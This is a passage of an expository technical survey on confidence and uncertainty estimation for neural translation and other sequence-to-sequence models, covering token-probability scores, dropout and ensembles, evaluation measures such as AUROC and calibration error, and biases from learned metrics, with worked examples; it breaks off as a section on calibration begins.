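# Confidence estimation for neural sequence-to-sequence models: Monte-Carlo dropout, attention signals and ensembles

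## Encoder-decoder models and the meaning of a confidence score

The aim of confidence estimation is to give each model output a number that is high when the output is right and low when it is wrong. Sequence-to-sequence models turn one sequence into another, such as an Estonian sentence into an English one, a recording into a transcript, or a long article into a summary. Many of them have an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another part writes the output piece by piece. Such a model produces an output for any input, including inputs it cannot handle, and the output usually looks fine either way.

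The Estonian sentence *Tanganjikast püütakse niiluse ahvenat ja kapentat* means that people fish Nile perch and kapenta, a small sardine, from Lake Tanganyika. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) gave it to a model they had trained on 880,000 Estonian-English sentence pairs. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." The translation is grammatical but omits the fish, the lake and the fishing, and nobody who reads only English could tell from it that the original was about fishing.

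That model is old and small by present standards, but newer models have the same problem. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team examined 5,000 real-world translations by its own previous model and found at least one accuracy issue in 56.0% of them, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. A judge built from language models marked the errors, so the exact figures depend on that judge. The team notes that surface fluency rarely reveals such errors. Its newer model reduces the share of mistranslated samples by 43%.

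### How the model writes

The encoder turns each token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The decoder then writes the output from left to right. Before each new token, it gives every input token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to average the encoder's hidden states. This step is called cross-attention, and the weights measure how much each output token draws on each input token. In the Transformer, the standard design since 2017, every decoder layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, so a single output token has dozens of sets of weights.

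From the weighted average and the tokens already written, the decoder computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: raise e to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. Take the Estonian sentence *Kala magab*, "fish sleeps", and suppose that only three words are in the running for the first position. Their scores are 1.61 for "the", 1.39 for "a" and 0 for "one". The exponentials are about 5, 4 and 1, and the probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

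The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here are two possible translations of the sleeping fish, leaving out the marker with which real systems end a sentence:

| Output | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fish sleeps | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
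| a fish sleeps | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.252 |

A decoder that always takes the most probable next token starts with "the" and ends up with the less probable sentence. After "the", some of the probability goes to "sleeping", as in "the sleeping fish", which leaves "the fish" less probable than "a fish". Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the few most probable partial outputs at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both "the" and "a" after the first step. After the second, it keeps "a fish" at 0.36 and "the fish" at 0.30, drops "the sleeping" at 0.15, and goes on to produce "a fish sleeps".

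It is infeasible to check every possible sentence. Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that a vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L sequences of length L, and that the model would need a separate pass for each one. With 32,000 tokens and sentences of length 20, that is about 10^90 passes. Beam search finds good candidates with little computation, but it may miss the most probable sentence. Because nobody can compute the model's full distribution over sentences, every score meant to describe that distribution is limited too.

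Products of many probabilities become very small, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. For "a fish sleeps", the three natural logarithms are −0.916, −0.105 and −0.357, which sum to −1.378 and average −0.46 per token. That average, the length-normalised log-probability, is the simplest confidence score. It requires no extra computation when the model has just generated the sentence. For a sentence from elsewhere, the score comes from forced decoding, in which the model runs over the given words and returns their probabilities without generating anything new.

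Later sections also rely on dropout, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2014 to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples. Dropout sets the outputs of a new random selection of the network's units to zero at every training step. At a rate of 0.3, which Fomicheva and colleagues used, this affects about three units in ten. The network therefore cannot rely too heavily on any single unit. In ordinary use after training, dropout is off and every unit is active.

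Monte-Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the model several times on the same input and measures how much the results vary. An ensemble uses several copies of the model, trained separately from different random starting points, and measures how much their outputs differ. An attention score measures how widely the cross-attention weights from a single run spread over the input.

### Uncertainty, confidence and quality

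People often use "uncertainty", "confidence" and "quality" interchangeably. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish the first two by what each depends on. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the input and describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. Confidence, C(x, y), depends on the input and one particular output. Quality depends on whether the output means the same thing as the source, which nothing inside the model can determine.

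The first word of the fish sentence illustrates uncertainty, confidence and quality. The model's confidence is 0.5 for "the", 0.4 for "a" and 0.1 for "one". Uncertainty is the spread of this distribution, usually measured by entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the options. Here it is 0.94, whichever word the model goes on to write. Estonian has no articles, so "the" and "a" are equally good translations here, even though the model is more confident in "the".

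In their 2023 experiments on question answering, Lin and colleagues found that confidence indicated whether a given answer was correct more reliably than uncertainty did, and they criticise earlier work for using an uncertainty score to judge individual answers. *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024) compares the probability of an answer with the spread of meanings among sampled answers, using questions that require combining several facts. Its results suggest that neither measure is sufficient alone. Low-probability answers still tended strongly to be wrong when the samples agreed, and many answers were right even when the samples varied widely. Both findings come from question answering, where answers are easy to check, whereas translation allows far more correct outputs.

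Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, observe that researchers frequently use uncertainty as a stand-in for confidence. As a result, "calibration", the agreement between a stated confidence and the observed rate of correct outputs, has two meanings. Some papers compare correctness with the model's confidence in a particular output, and others compare it with the model's uncertainty over the possible outputs.

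A more basic reason to keep confidence and quality apart is that softmax probabilities also tend towards overconfidence, as Fomicheva and colleagues warn. A network can put most of its probability on one prediction even when the input is far from anything in its training data. The probabilities must add up to one over the vocabulary, which has no entry for inputs the model can't handle unless the model is trained to use one.

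### Two reasons to be uncertain

A model can be uncertain because the task leaves room for several answers, or because the model has not learned enough. Malinin and Gales call the first data uncertainty and the second knowledge uncertainty; other authors write "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The choice between "a fish" and "the fish" is data uncertainty. A perfect translator with only *Kala magab* to go on would hesitate too, and more training would not help. The fish of Lake Tanganyika look like a case of knowledge uncertainty. *Kapenta* is the sort of word that a training set of 880,000 sentence pairs may hardly contain, and more text about African lakes would probably have helped. (When Fomicheva and colleagues ran the model on that sentence with dropout left on, its outputs scattered widely.)

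Malinin and Gales think total uncertainty is worth splitting into its two parts, because knowledge uncertainty is the part that reveals an unfamiliar input, and their ensembles make the split possible. Lin and colleagues measure only the total. They regard the split as difficult and seldom necessary in applications, and they add that if all the inputs are about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should still put those with the highest knowledge uncertainty at the top.

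That condition is hard to meet in translation, where the same paragraph can contain a date or product code with one correct rendering and an idiom that may have ten. A score that combines the two sources will flag the idiom that the model translated well and miss the rare noun that it got wrong. The case for at least trying to separate them therefore seems stronger in translation than in short-answer questions.

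The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. If the model is also given the sentence before *Kala magab*, it may become obvious which fish is meant, in which case the uncertainty came from the set-up rather than the task. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) argues that the two-way split is too coarse for generated text and proposes a two-dimensional taxonomy instead. The older terms are still widely used, partly because ensembles provide a definite way to compute the two quantities.

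### What the scores are for

The most common use of a confidence score is triage. When a translation agency has more machine output than its editors can read, they can use the scores to decide where to start. In a stricter version, the system abstains when the score falls below a threshold, and either returns nothing or passes the input to a person. Lin and colleagues call this selective generation, and mention medical and legal questions as places where it would matter.

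Developers can also use confidence scores to clean up training data. They often enlarge a training set by back-translation, in which a model translates real sentences from the target language back into the source language, but some of the resulting artificial pairs are bad. In 2019, Wang and colleagues used Monte-Carlo dropout scores to give doubtful pairs less weight. A year later, Fomicheva and colleagues tried the same scores for predicting translation quality and found that those that had worked best for back-translation did not work well for this task, so a score that is good for one purpose can evidently be poor for another, even with the same kind of model.

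Finally, a score can be used to choose between candidates, whether they come from different systems or from repeated runs of one system. Recent entries in translation competitions show that scores now have to compete with other selection methods. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to produce a pool of candidates for each source segment. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and a round-robin vote decides the winner. This procedure does not require the translator's internal probabilities.

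To sort translations, a confidence score only has to put them in roughly the right order. Using a fixed threshold to decide when to abstain requires a given score to correspond to the same risk from one day's input to the next, which is much harder to achieve.

### From statistical translation to language models

Speech recognition had confidence measures before translation did. In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, an early landmark for translation, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) tried to predict whether whole sentences and single words were correct in Chinese-to-English output from the statistical systems of the time. It was not obvious, and still is not, what "correct" means for a translation, so they had to propose several definitions.

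This work grew into quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. Some of the early features, called glass-box features, came from inside the translation system, such as the number of candidates on its list of best translations. Others, called black-box features, came from the text of the source and the translation, sometimes with the help of other text collections, and were available to anyone who could see the output. The best estimators came to rely less on glass-box features, and by 2017 they were separate neural networks that learned from translations people had already marked and didn't use the translation system's internal numbers.

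Such an estimator needs a lot of labelled data, and Malinin and Gales list further objections to training a separate error detector. Its word-level labels usually come from aligning the output with one reference translation, which penalises legitimate changes of word order. The detector cannot distinguish errors caused by data uncertainty from those caused by knowledge uncertainty. It can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as the translation model can.

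The alternative was to use signals from the model itself. In 2017, Rikters and Fishel used the spread of attention weights as a sign of translation quality in recurrent networks, the predecessors of the Transformer. In 2018, Dong and colleagues applied uncertainty scores to semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a formal query. Much of the later discussion rests on two studies from 2020. Fomicheva and colleagues compared probability, dropout and attention scores with human ratings in six language pairs, and Malinin and Gales worked out the theory for ensembles and tested it on translation and speech recognition.

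Since then, machine translation has shifted towards large language models. Most of the 36 systems that participants submitted to the 2025 round of the main annual translation competition used them, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning that a single network processes the source sentence and its translation as one continuous text, without a separate encoder. Encoder-decoder translators are still being built, however. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, builds one translator of each type from the same family of language models.

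How well the older methods carry over to decoder-only models depends on the score. Token probabilities and entropies carry over unchanged, because a decoder-only model also writes one token at a time and multiplies the same kind of probabilities. Some commercial services return them with the text. A low probability may still mean only that the model is dividing probability among several valid wordings, as Marashian and colleagues stress and as happened with "a" and "the" above. Measuring how much repeated samples differ also carries over, and it requires only the text.

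The other scores are less well suited to large decoder-only language models. Monte-Carlo dropout requires access to the weights and best suits models trained with dropout, which many large language models were not. An ensemble of separately trained copies is possible in principle, but few organisations could afford to train one at that size. Decoder-only models also have no exact counterpart to cross-attention. The closest is the part of their self-attention that falls on the source tokens, and a score designed for cross-attention needs to be tested again before it is used there.

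Users can also ask a language model to rate its confidence in its own translation, which they could not do with older translation systems. Marashian and colleagues prompted two open models to rate individual words and tokens of their own translations. These verbal ratings detected errors about as well as the models' internal probabilities and entropies, though results varied by model. The two kinds of score showed little or no correlation with each other.

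## How a confidence score is tested against real errors

Testing a confidence score requires a set of outputs with their scores and a separate judgement of how good each output is. The judgement is the harder part, because what counts as an error depends on the task.

### What counts as an error

In speech recognition, a transcript can be checked against the words the speaker said. Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the speaker said "the fish sleeps in the lake" and the transcript reads "the fish sleep in lake", one word is wrong and one is missing, which gives 2/6, or 33%. Aligning the two texts also shows which words are wrong. In their speech experiments, Malinin and Gales used this alignment to label individual tokens as errors, but only for substitutions and insertions, because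 a missing word leaves no token to label.

In semantic parsing, a common test is exact match, which counts the model's query as correct only if it is identical to the reference query. This is easy to compute but strict, so a database query that lists the same two conditions in the opposite order may count as wrong even though it returns the same answer.

Translation is messier, and people judge it in several ways. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian") and the bad translation "I don't speak Spanish!" In direct assessment, a rater scores the translation from 0 to 100, here 25. In error-span annotation, the rater marks the wrong words and labels each error minor or major. In post-editing, a translator corrects the output,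 and the amount of correction measures its quality. Here the translator changes two words out of four, ignoring punctuation.

In the 2025 competition, annotators for 14 of the 16 language pairs marked the error spans and then gave a score from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, the score came directly from the marked errors, generally with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

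Which method looks best can depend on the kind of human judgement used to test it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared automatic translation metrics with a competition's original human ratings and then with detailed error marking, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) found that the ranking mostly held when the criterion changed, for example from how well a translation keeps the meaning to how well it reads. The two results are probably compatible, because the two sets of human scores in the 2021 study correlated only weakly, so no metric could have matched both.

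### Why a low BLEU score need not mean a bad translation

BLEU, the best-known automatic metric, scores output without human raters by comparing it with a reference translation. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

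Fomicheva and colleagues give an Estonian sentence with the reference translation "This could however lead to a split between the inner and outer view." Their model wrote "Then there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints", which they present as a high-quality translation. Four of its eleven words occur in the reference ("a", "split", "between" and "and"), as do two of its ten word pairs, one of its nine triples and none of its four-word sequences. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these four proportions, so a single zero makes the score 0. The failed translation about fishing, with its silver thread and candle from Tanzeri, also has a BLEU score of 0. Practitioners smooth the formula for single sentences to avoid this, but the good translation still gets little credit for its synonyms.

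If a model is rightly confident in a good paraphrase with a low BLEU score, a test based on BLEU counts that confidence as a mistake. Malinin and Gales, who used sentence-level BLEU in 2020, warned that although a high score indicates a good translation, a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a bad one. They considered human ratings a better but more expensive test.

Fomicheva and Specia tested automatic metrics on statistical and early neural systems and found that, on average, the metrics were less reliable on bad translations than on good ones. Bad translations have few matches with the reference, and they contain many kinds of error whose seriousness is hard to measure. Human raters were less consistent on them too. Metrics can also misjudge good translations, which can legitimately differ from the reference in many ways, so labels from such metrics are noisy at both ends of the scale.

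### The measures, on six translations

Here are six invented translations with a human rating and two invented confidence scores. A rating of 70 or more counts as correct.

| Translation | Human rating | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | yes | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 80 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 40 | no | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 75 | yes | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 30 | no | 0.4 | 0.95 |
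| 6 | 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.94 |

Score A has one fault in its ordering: translation 3, which is bad, ranks above translation 4, which is good.

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the points lie to a straight line when score is plotted against rating. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. For each translation, we subtract the average score (0.6) from its score and the average rating (55) from its rating, then multiply the two differences. For Score A, these products add up to 38.5, the squared score differences to 0.34, and the squared rating differences to 5,500, so the correlation is 38.5 / √(0.34 × 5,500) = 0.89.

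**Spearman correlation** does the same with ranks, so only the order matters. Without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a translation's two ranks and n is the number of translations. Only translations 3 and 4 have ranks that differ, each by one place, which gives 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

The **area under the ROC curve** (AUROC) requires each output to be labelled correct or incorrect. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines the area as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output is scored as more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For example, three correct and three incorrect translations make nine such pairs. Score A ranks eight of them in the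 right order, so its area is 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The choice of cut-off for "correct" can change the area considerably. If the cut-off rises from 70 to 80, translation 4 counts as an error and the area for Score A rises to a perfect 1, even though the scores and ratings are the same.

**Average precision**, a way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve, suits a search for errors. An editor checks the translations from the lowest score upwards and, at each error, notes what share of the translations checked so far were wrong. Average precision is the mean of these shares. With Score A the order is 6, 5, 4, 3, and the shares at the three errors are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. A random score has an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of errors, which makes results on different data sets hard to compare. In Malinin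 and Gales's speech experiments, 3.8% of the tokens were wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 41.2% on recordings of meetings, so a random score would have reached those same levels.

A related measure, F1, applies to a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outputs that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong outputs that get flagged). Flagging everything below 0.5 on Score A catches translations 5 and 6 but misses translation 3, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

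The **prediction rejection ratio** measures how much a score helps when people replace the doubtful outputs with correct ones. Suppose an editor replaces all six translations, lowest Score A first. The number of errors left goes 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. In a perfect order it would go 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and in a random order it would fall by half an error each time on average. If each sequence is plotted as a curve, the ratio is the area between the random and Score A curves divided by the area between the random and perfect curves. For Score A that is 3.5/4.5, or 78%. An uninformative score gets 0%, a perfect ordering gets 100%, and a score that is higher for bad outputs than for good ones gets a negative ratio.

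With yes-or-no labels, this ratio always equals twice the area under the ROC curve minus one, so it adds no information to that area. It is more useful when errors differ in size. Malinin and Gales used it with sentence-level word error rate and BLEU. On the audiobook recordings, 55 to 75% of their transcripts had error rates of at most 10%, and a few had much higher ones, so even a few well-chosen replacements improved the average a lot. BLEU scores were spread much more evenly, and the best possible order was not much better than a random one. Dividing by the best possible gain makes the two tasks easier to compare, though it can't correct for good translations with low BLEU scores.

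### Good order, bad calibration

**Expected calibration error** asks whether the scores are right as probabilities. Marashian and colleagues define it by sorting the N outputs into K bins according to their confidence:

ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here |Bᵢ| is the number of outputs in bin i, accᵢ is the share of them that are correct, and confᵢ is their average confidence. With two bins split at 0.5, translations 1 to 4 fall in the upper bin. Their average Score A is 0.75 and three of the four are correct, so the gap is zero. Translations 5 and 6 fall in the lower bin. Their average is 0.3 and neither is correct, so the gap is 0.3. The result is (4/6) × 0 + (2/6) × 0.3 = 0.10.

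Score B puts the six translations in exactly the right order. But its values are all above 0.9 and average 0.965, even though only half of the translations are correct.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 1 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.89 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 1 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 78% | 100% |
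| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.465 |

Score B is the better choice for an editor deciding what to read first. But a system that used Score B to publish every translation with a confidence above 0.9 would publish all three errors. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for every translation has a calibration error of zero on this set but is useless for sorting.

The verbal ratings that Marashian and colleagues collected show a milder version of this. With Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024, ratings from 0 to 1 for each word had an average F1 of 0.16 at finding errors, compared with 0.13 for the entropy of the token probabilities. But the ratings' calibration error was almost five times that of entropy, 0.24 against 0.05.

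Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor ordering. With enough rated outputs, developers can fit a rising curve that converts scores into observed success rates without changing their order. A score like the average log-probability needs such a curve anyway, because it is a negative number and not a probability of being correct. Measuring calibration error also takes plenty of data. With ten bins instead of two, each of the six translations has its own bin under Score A, and the error rises from 0.10 to 0.33.

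### The 2020 data set of Fomicheva and colleagues

Before 2020, the collections available for testing internal scores against human ratings had only a few hundred rated segments per language pair, and the translations came from systems that outsiders could not run. Fomicheva and colleagues built a larger set and released it with the translation models, so other researchers can compute any new score on the same translations.

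The set covers six language pairs, with about 10,000 Wikipedia sentences for each. The team took sentences of 50 to 150 characters and excluded those in recently published collections of parallel Wikipedia text, which people often use for training. For English-German and English-Chinese, where the models were strong, they picked sentences that shared little vocabulary with the training data to get enough bad translations.

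Three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. Under the guidelines, incorrect translations received 0 to 10, those with major mistakes 30 to 50, and those that closely preserve the meaning 70 to 90. If the three ratings were more than 30 points apart, a rating from another translator replaced the most divergent one, and this continued until the ratings converged. Three more translators from a different company rated every segment of the development and test data, for six ratings per segment.

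Some raters are stricter than others, and some use more of the scale. The team therefore standardised each rating by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. An 80 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 70 from someone who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A segment's final score is the average of its standardised ratings. Each language pair has 7,000 segments for training supervised estimators, 1,000 for development, and two test sets of 1,000, one of which the team kept back for future work.

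The raw ratings differ greatly between the pairs:

| Language pair | Training sentence pairs | Average rating | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 23.7 million | 84.8 | 80.7 to 92.7 |
| English-Chinese | 22.6 million | 67.0 | 58.7 to 79.0 |
| Romanian-English | 3.9 million | 68.8 | 50.1 to 92.3 |
| Estonian-English | 880,000 | 64.4 | 40.5 to 89.3 |
| Sinhala-English | 647,000 | 51.4 | 26.0 to 77.7 |
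| Nepali-English | 564,000 | 37.7 | 23.3 to 49.0 |

### How a narrow range of quality lowers correlation

Every method that Fomicheva and colleagues tried did far worse on English-German than on Romanian-English. Even for their best supervised estimator, trained on thousands of rated translations, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.27. They attributed this mainly to the narrow range of quality in the German translations, most of which were good.

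A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a confidence score equals the true quality plus random noise. If quality has a standard deviation of σ and the noise has a standard deviation of τ, the correlation between score and quality is

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

If the noise is 30 rating points and quality also varies by 30 points, the correlation is 0.71. If quality varies by only 9 points, the correlation falls to 0.29, although the score is as accurate as before. The middle halves of the Romanian and German ratings would imply standard deviations of about 30 and 9 if the ratings followed a bell curve. They don't, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the difference in range alone could account for most of the gap.

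The spread of quality scores can't explain every result in the data set. The middle half of the scores covers a wider range for Sinhala-English than for any other language pair, yet every method did worse there than on Romanian-English. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that a larger model and too little training data made the internal confidence scores less reliable for Sinhala and Nepali.

Outliers can inflate a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), which examined how well metrics rank whole translation systems, found that a few systems of very different quality from the rest can have a disproportionate influence on the correlation. A metric can then look excellent because it scores a bad system low, even when that system is obviously bad without a metric.

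The problem of narrow range becomes more pressing as translation systems improve. Lavie and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2025 competition responded by selecting source texts that an automatic estimator predicted would be hard to translate, and by collecting human ratings for the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. This makes the methods easier to tell apart, but the results describe difficult text rather than everyday use. It is safest to compare scores within one language pair and one set of translations, because equally good scores may have a correlation of 0.3 on one pair and 0.6 on another.

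### When a metric supplies the true quality

Human ratings of a new model's translations are expensive to collect, so researchers often measure "true" quality with a learned metric, usually a network trained on past human ratings. This is a problem when one of the methods being tested is related to that metric.

Translation 3 in the table shows why. Suppose it is a fluent mistranslation that the learned metric wrongly labels correct. Score A also rates it too highly, so under the metric's labels score A ranks every correct translation above every incorrect one, and its area under the ROC curve rises from 0.89 to 1. Suppose a second score gives translation 3 the lowest confidence of all and ranks the others correctly. Its area is 1 under the human labels but only 0.75 under the metric's, because the metric's labels count its low confidence in translation 3 as an error.

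Santilli and colleagues prove that random label errors unrelated to the scores add noise and can pull results towards 0.5, but don't favour any method. They also prove that errors related to a score bias the comparison, and that more data won't remove this bias. Their question-answering experiments show the bias even without a learned metric. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and some word-overlap measures of correctness also favour short answers. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when such measures were used to judge correctness, but it ranked last when language models were used instead.

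Learned translation metrics can easily share errors. For example, COMET-22, which uses a reference translation, and COMETKiwi, which doesn't, were trained on the same human ratings. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) showed how far such relationships can distort results when a metric also selects the translations. They generated 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence and used COMET-22 to choose one. The average COMET-22 score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with BLEURT, another learned metric, distorted the COMET-22 scores similarly but less strongly. Evaluating with a different metric is therefore not enough if the two metrics have similar training data and architectures. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned participants in the 2025 competition that the preliminary automatic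 ranking might favour systems that select their output with such metrics, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, give a similar warning about their own results. They tested how well several scores, including a new one they propose, predict the quality of a model's own translations. They had no human ratings for these translations, so they measured quality with XCOMET, a metric that compares each translation with a reference. COMETKiwi did best in most of the tests, which they note may be partly because it belongs to the same family as XCOMET.

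Their paper also has results with human ratings, but these can't be used to measure the size of the bias. For one small English-German model, COMETKiwi correlated at 0.722 with XCOMET on the model's own translations, and at 0.365 with human ratings on translations by other systems. Their own score, which has no connection to XCOMET, fell even further, from 0.586 to 0.166. Since both the translations and the source of the ratings changed, much of the drop must have causes other than the bias.

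Santilli and colleagues recommend language models as judges because these agreed best with human annotators on question answering. That advice may not carry over to translation. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues found that language models were best at ranking whole systems, but older reference-based metrics such as chrF did better on individual segments, the level at which confidence scores have to work. They call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Santilli and colleagues also advise checking any such judge against human annotations before using it on a new task, and warn against using the same model both to produce the confidence score and to judge the answers.

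## The model's own token probabilities

When a model translates a sentence, it computes a probability for every token it writes and for every token it could have written instead. In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues tested three confidence scores that need only these probabilities and so can be computed in a single pass through the model.

### Three scores from one pass

The length-normalised log-probability is the average from the sleeping-fish example. For an output of T tokens, it is

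(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Dividing by T matters because every extra token multiplies the probability of the whole output by a number below one. Five tokens with probability 0.7 each give a product of 0.17, while twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.12. The raw product therefore ranks the shorter sentence higher, although the model was less sure of every word in it. The average log-probabilities, −0.36 and −0.11, correctly rank the longer sentence higher.

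Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, used the raw product of token probabilities as one of their baselines. When Whisper Large V3, an encoder-decoder speech model from OpenAI, translated speech from four languages into English, the product's correlation with quality, as scored by the learned metric XCOMET, was only 0.05 to 0.21. The average token entropy reached 0.30 to 0.40 on the same outputs. Output length probably explains some of that gap, but they did not test the averaged log-probability, so it is hard to say how much. In English-German text translation, entropy mostly correlated less strongly with quality than the product did.

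Average softmax entropy is the mean of the entropies at each step, taken over the whole vocabulary V:

−(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

For "a fish sleeps", the entropy at the first position was 0.94. If one alternative takes all the remaining probability at each of the other two positions, their entropies are 0.33 and 0.61, and the average over all three positions is 0.63.

The third score is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, which is the square root of the difference between the mean of their squares and the square of their mean. It is 0.34 for "a fish sleeps". High entropy and high dispersion are both meant to indicate a bad translation.

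To motivate the third score, Fomicheva and colleagues compare an output whose two words have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 with one in which both words have 0.5. The mean probability is 0.5 in both cases, although the model may have behaved very differently. The average log-probability already penalises the uneven pair, at −1.20 compared with −0.69 for the even one. However, it cannot distinguish [0.1, 0.9] from [0.3, 0.3], because both have a product of 0.09.

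### Two translations with nearly the same average

Human raters gave two Estonian-English translations from the 2020 data scores of 62 and 1 out of 100. The translation rated 1 had a slightly higher average log-probability, −0.48 compared with −0.50 for the other.

Their token-by-token patterns were quite different. In the bad translation the probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring words. Common function words, such as articles and prepositions, had very high probabilities, and the content words had low ones. Some invented numbers show how this can leave the average unchanged:

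| Token probabilities | Average log-probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.25, 0.97, 0.97, 0.25 | −0.48 | 0.64 |

A decoder can often predict "the" or "of" from the English it has already generated, regardless of how well it has encoded the source. These easy tokens raise the average probability and hide low probabilities on the words that determine the meaning.

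A similar problem arises within words, because many words consist of several tokens. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, uses Whisper's token probabilities to find doubtful words and compares three ways of combining the log-probabilities of a word's tokens. The minimum and the sum worked about equally well, and both worked better than the mean. This makes sense, since one wrong token is enough to make a word wrong.

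### How well the scores tracked human ratings

These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings that Fomicheva and colleagues reported in 2020, with the signs of entropy and dispersion reversed so that higher is better for all three:

| Language pair | Log-probability | Entropy | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian-English | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.595 |
| Estonian-English | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.471 |
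| Nepali-English | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.418 |
| English-Chinese | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.301 |
| English-German | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.264 |

Log-probability did best on the two pairs with a medium amount of training data, entropy on the two with the least, and dispersion on the two with the most. With only two pairs in each group, that may be a coincidence. The gains over log-probability are also small, at most 0.06, and the averages over all six pairs are almost identical (0.41, 0.40 and 0.42).

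The correlation depends far more on the language pair than on the score. For the Romanian ratings, the correlation of 0.647 means that a linear fit to the log-probabilities explains 42% of the variation. For English-German, the figure is 4%, largely because the German translations vary little in quality.

Results since then have been just as uneven. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) fine-tuned two small encoder-decoder models, BART and Flan-T5, and measured how well average token probability ranked their outputs by quality. On German-English translation, the Spearman correlation with BLEU was 0.03 for BART and 0.37 for Flan-T5. On Russian-English, it was 0.53 for BART and 0.02 for Flan-T5. In summarisation, where they measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary, the correlation was about 0.6 on Reddit posts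 and between 0.08 and 0.16 on two sets of news articles. Average entropy was no more reliable.

Some of this unevenness must come from BLEU and the other overlap measures. The published correlations are also absolute values, so a score that ranked the outputs backwards would look as good as one that ranked them correctly. Even so, a good result for one model and data set is clearly weak evidence that the score will work on the next.

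### The dispute over calibration

Correlations like these measure ordering rather than calibration, and on calibration two early studies gave opposite answers.

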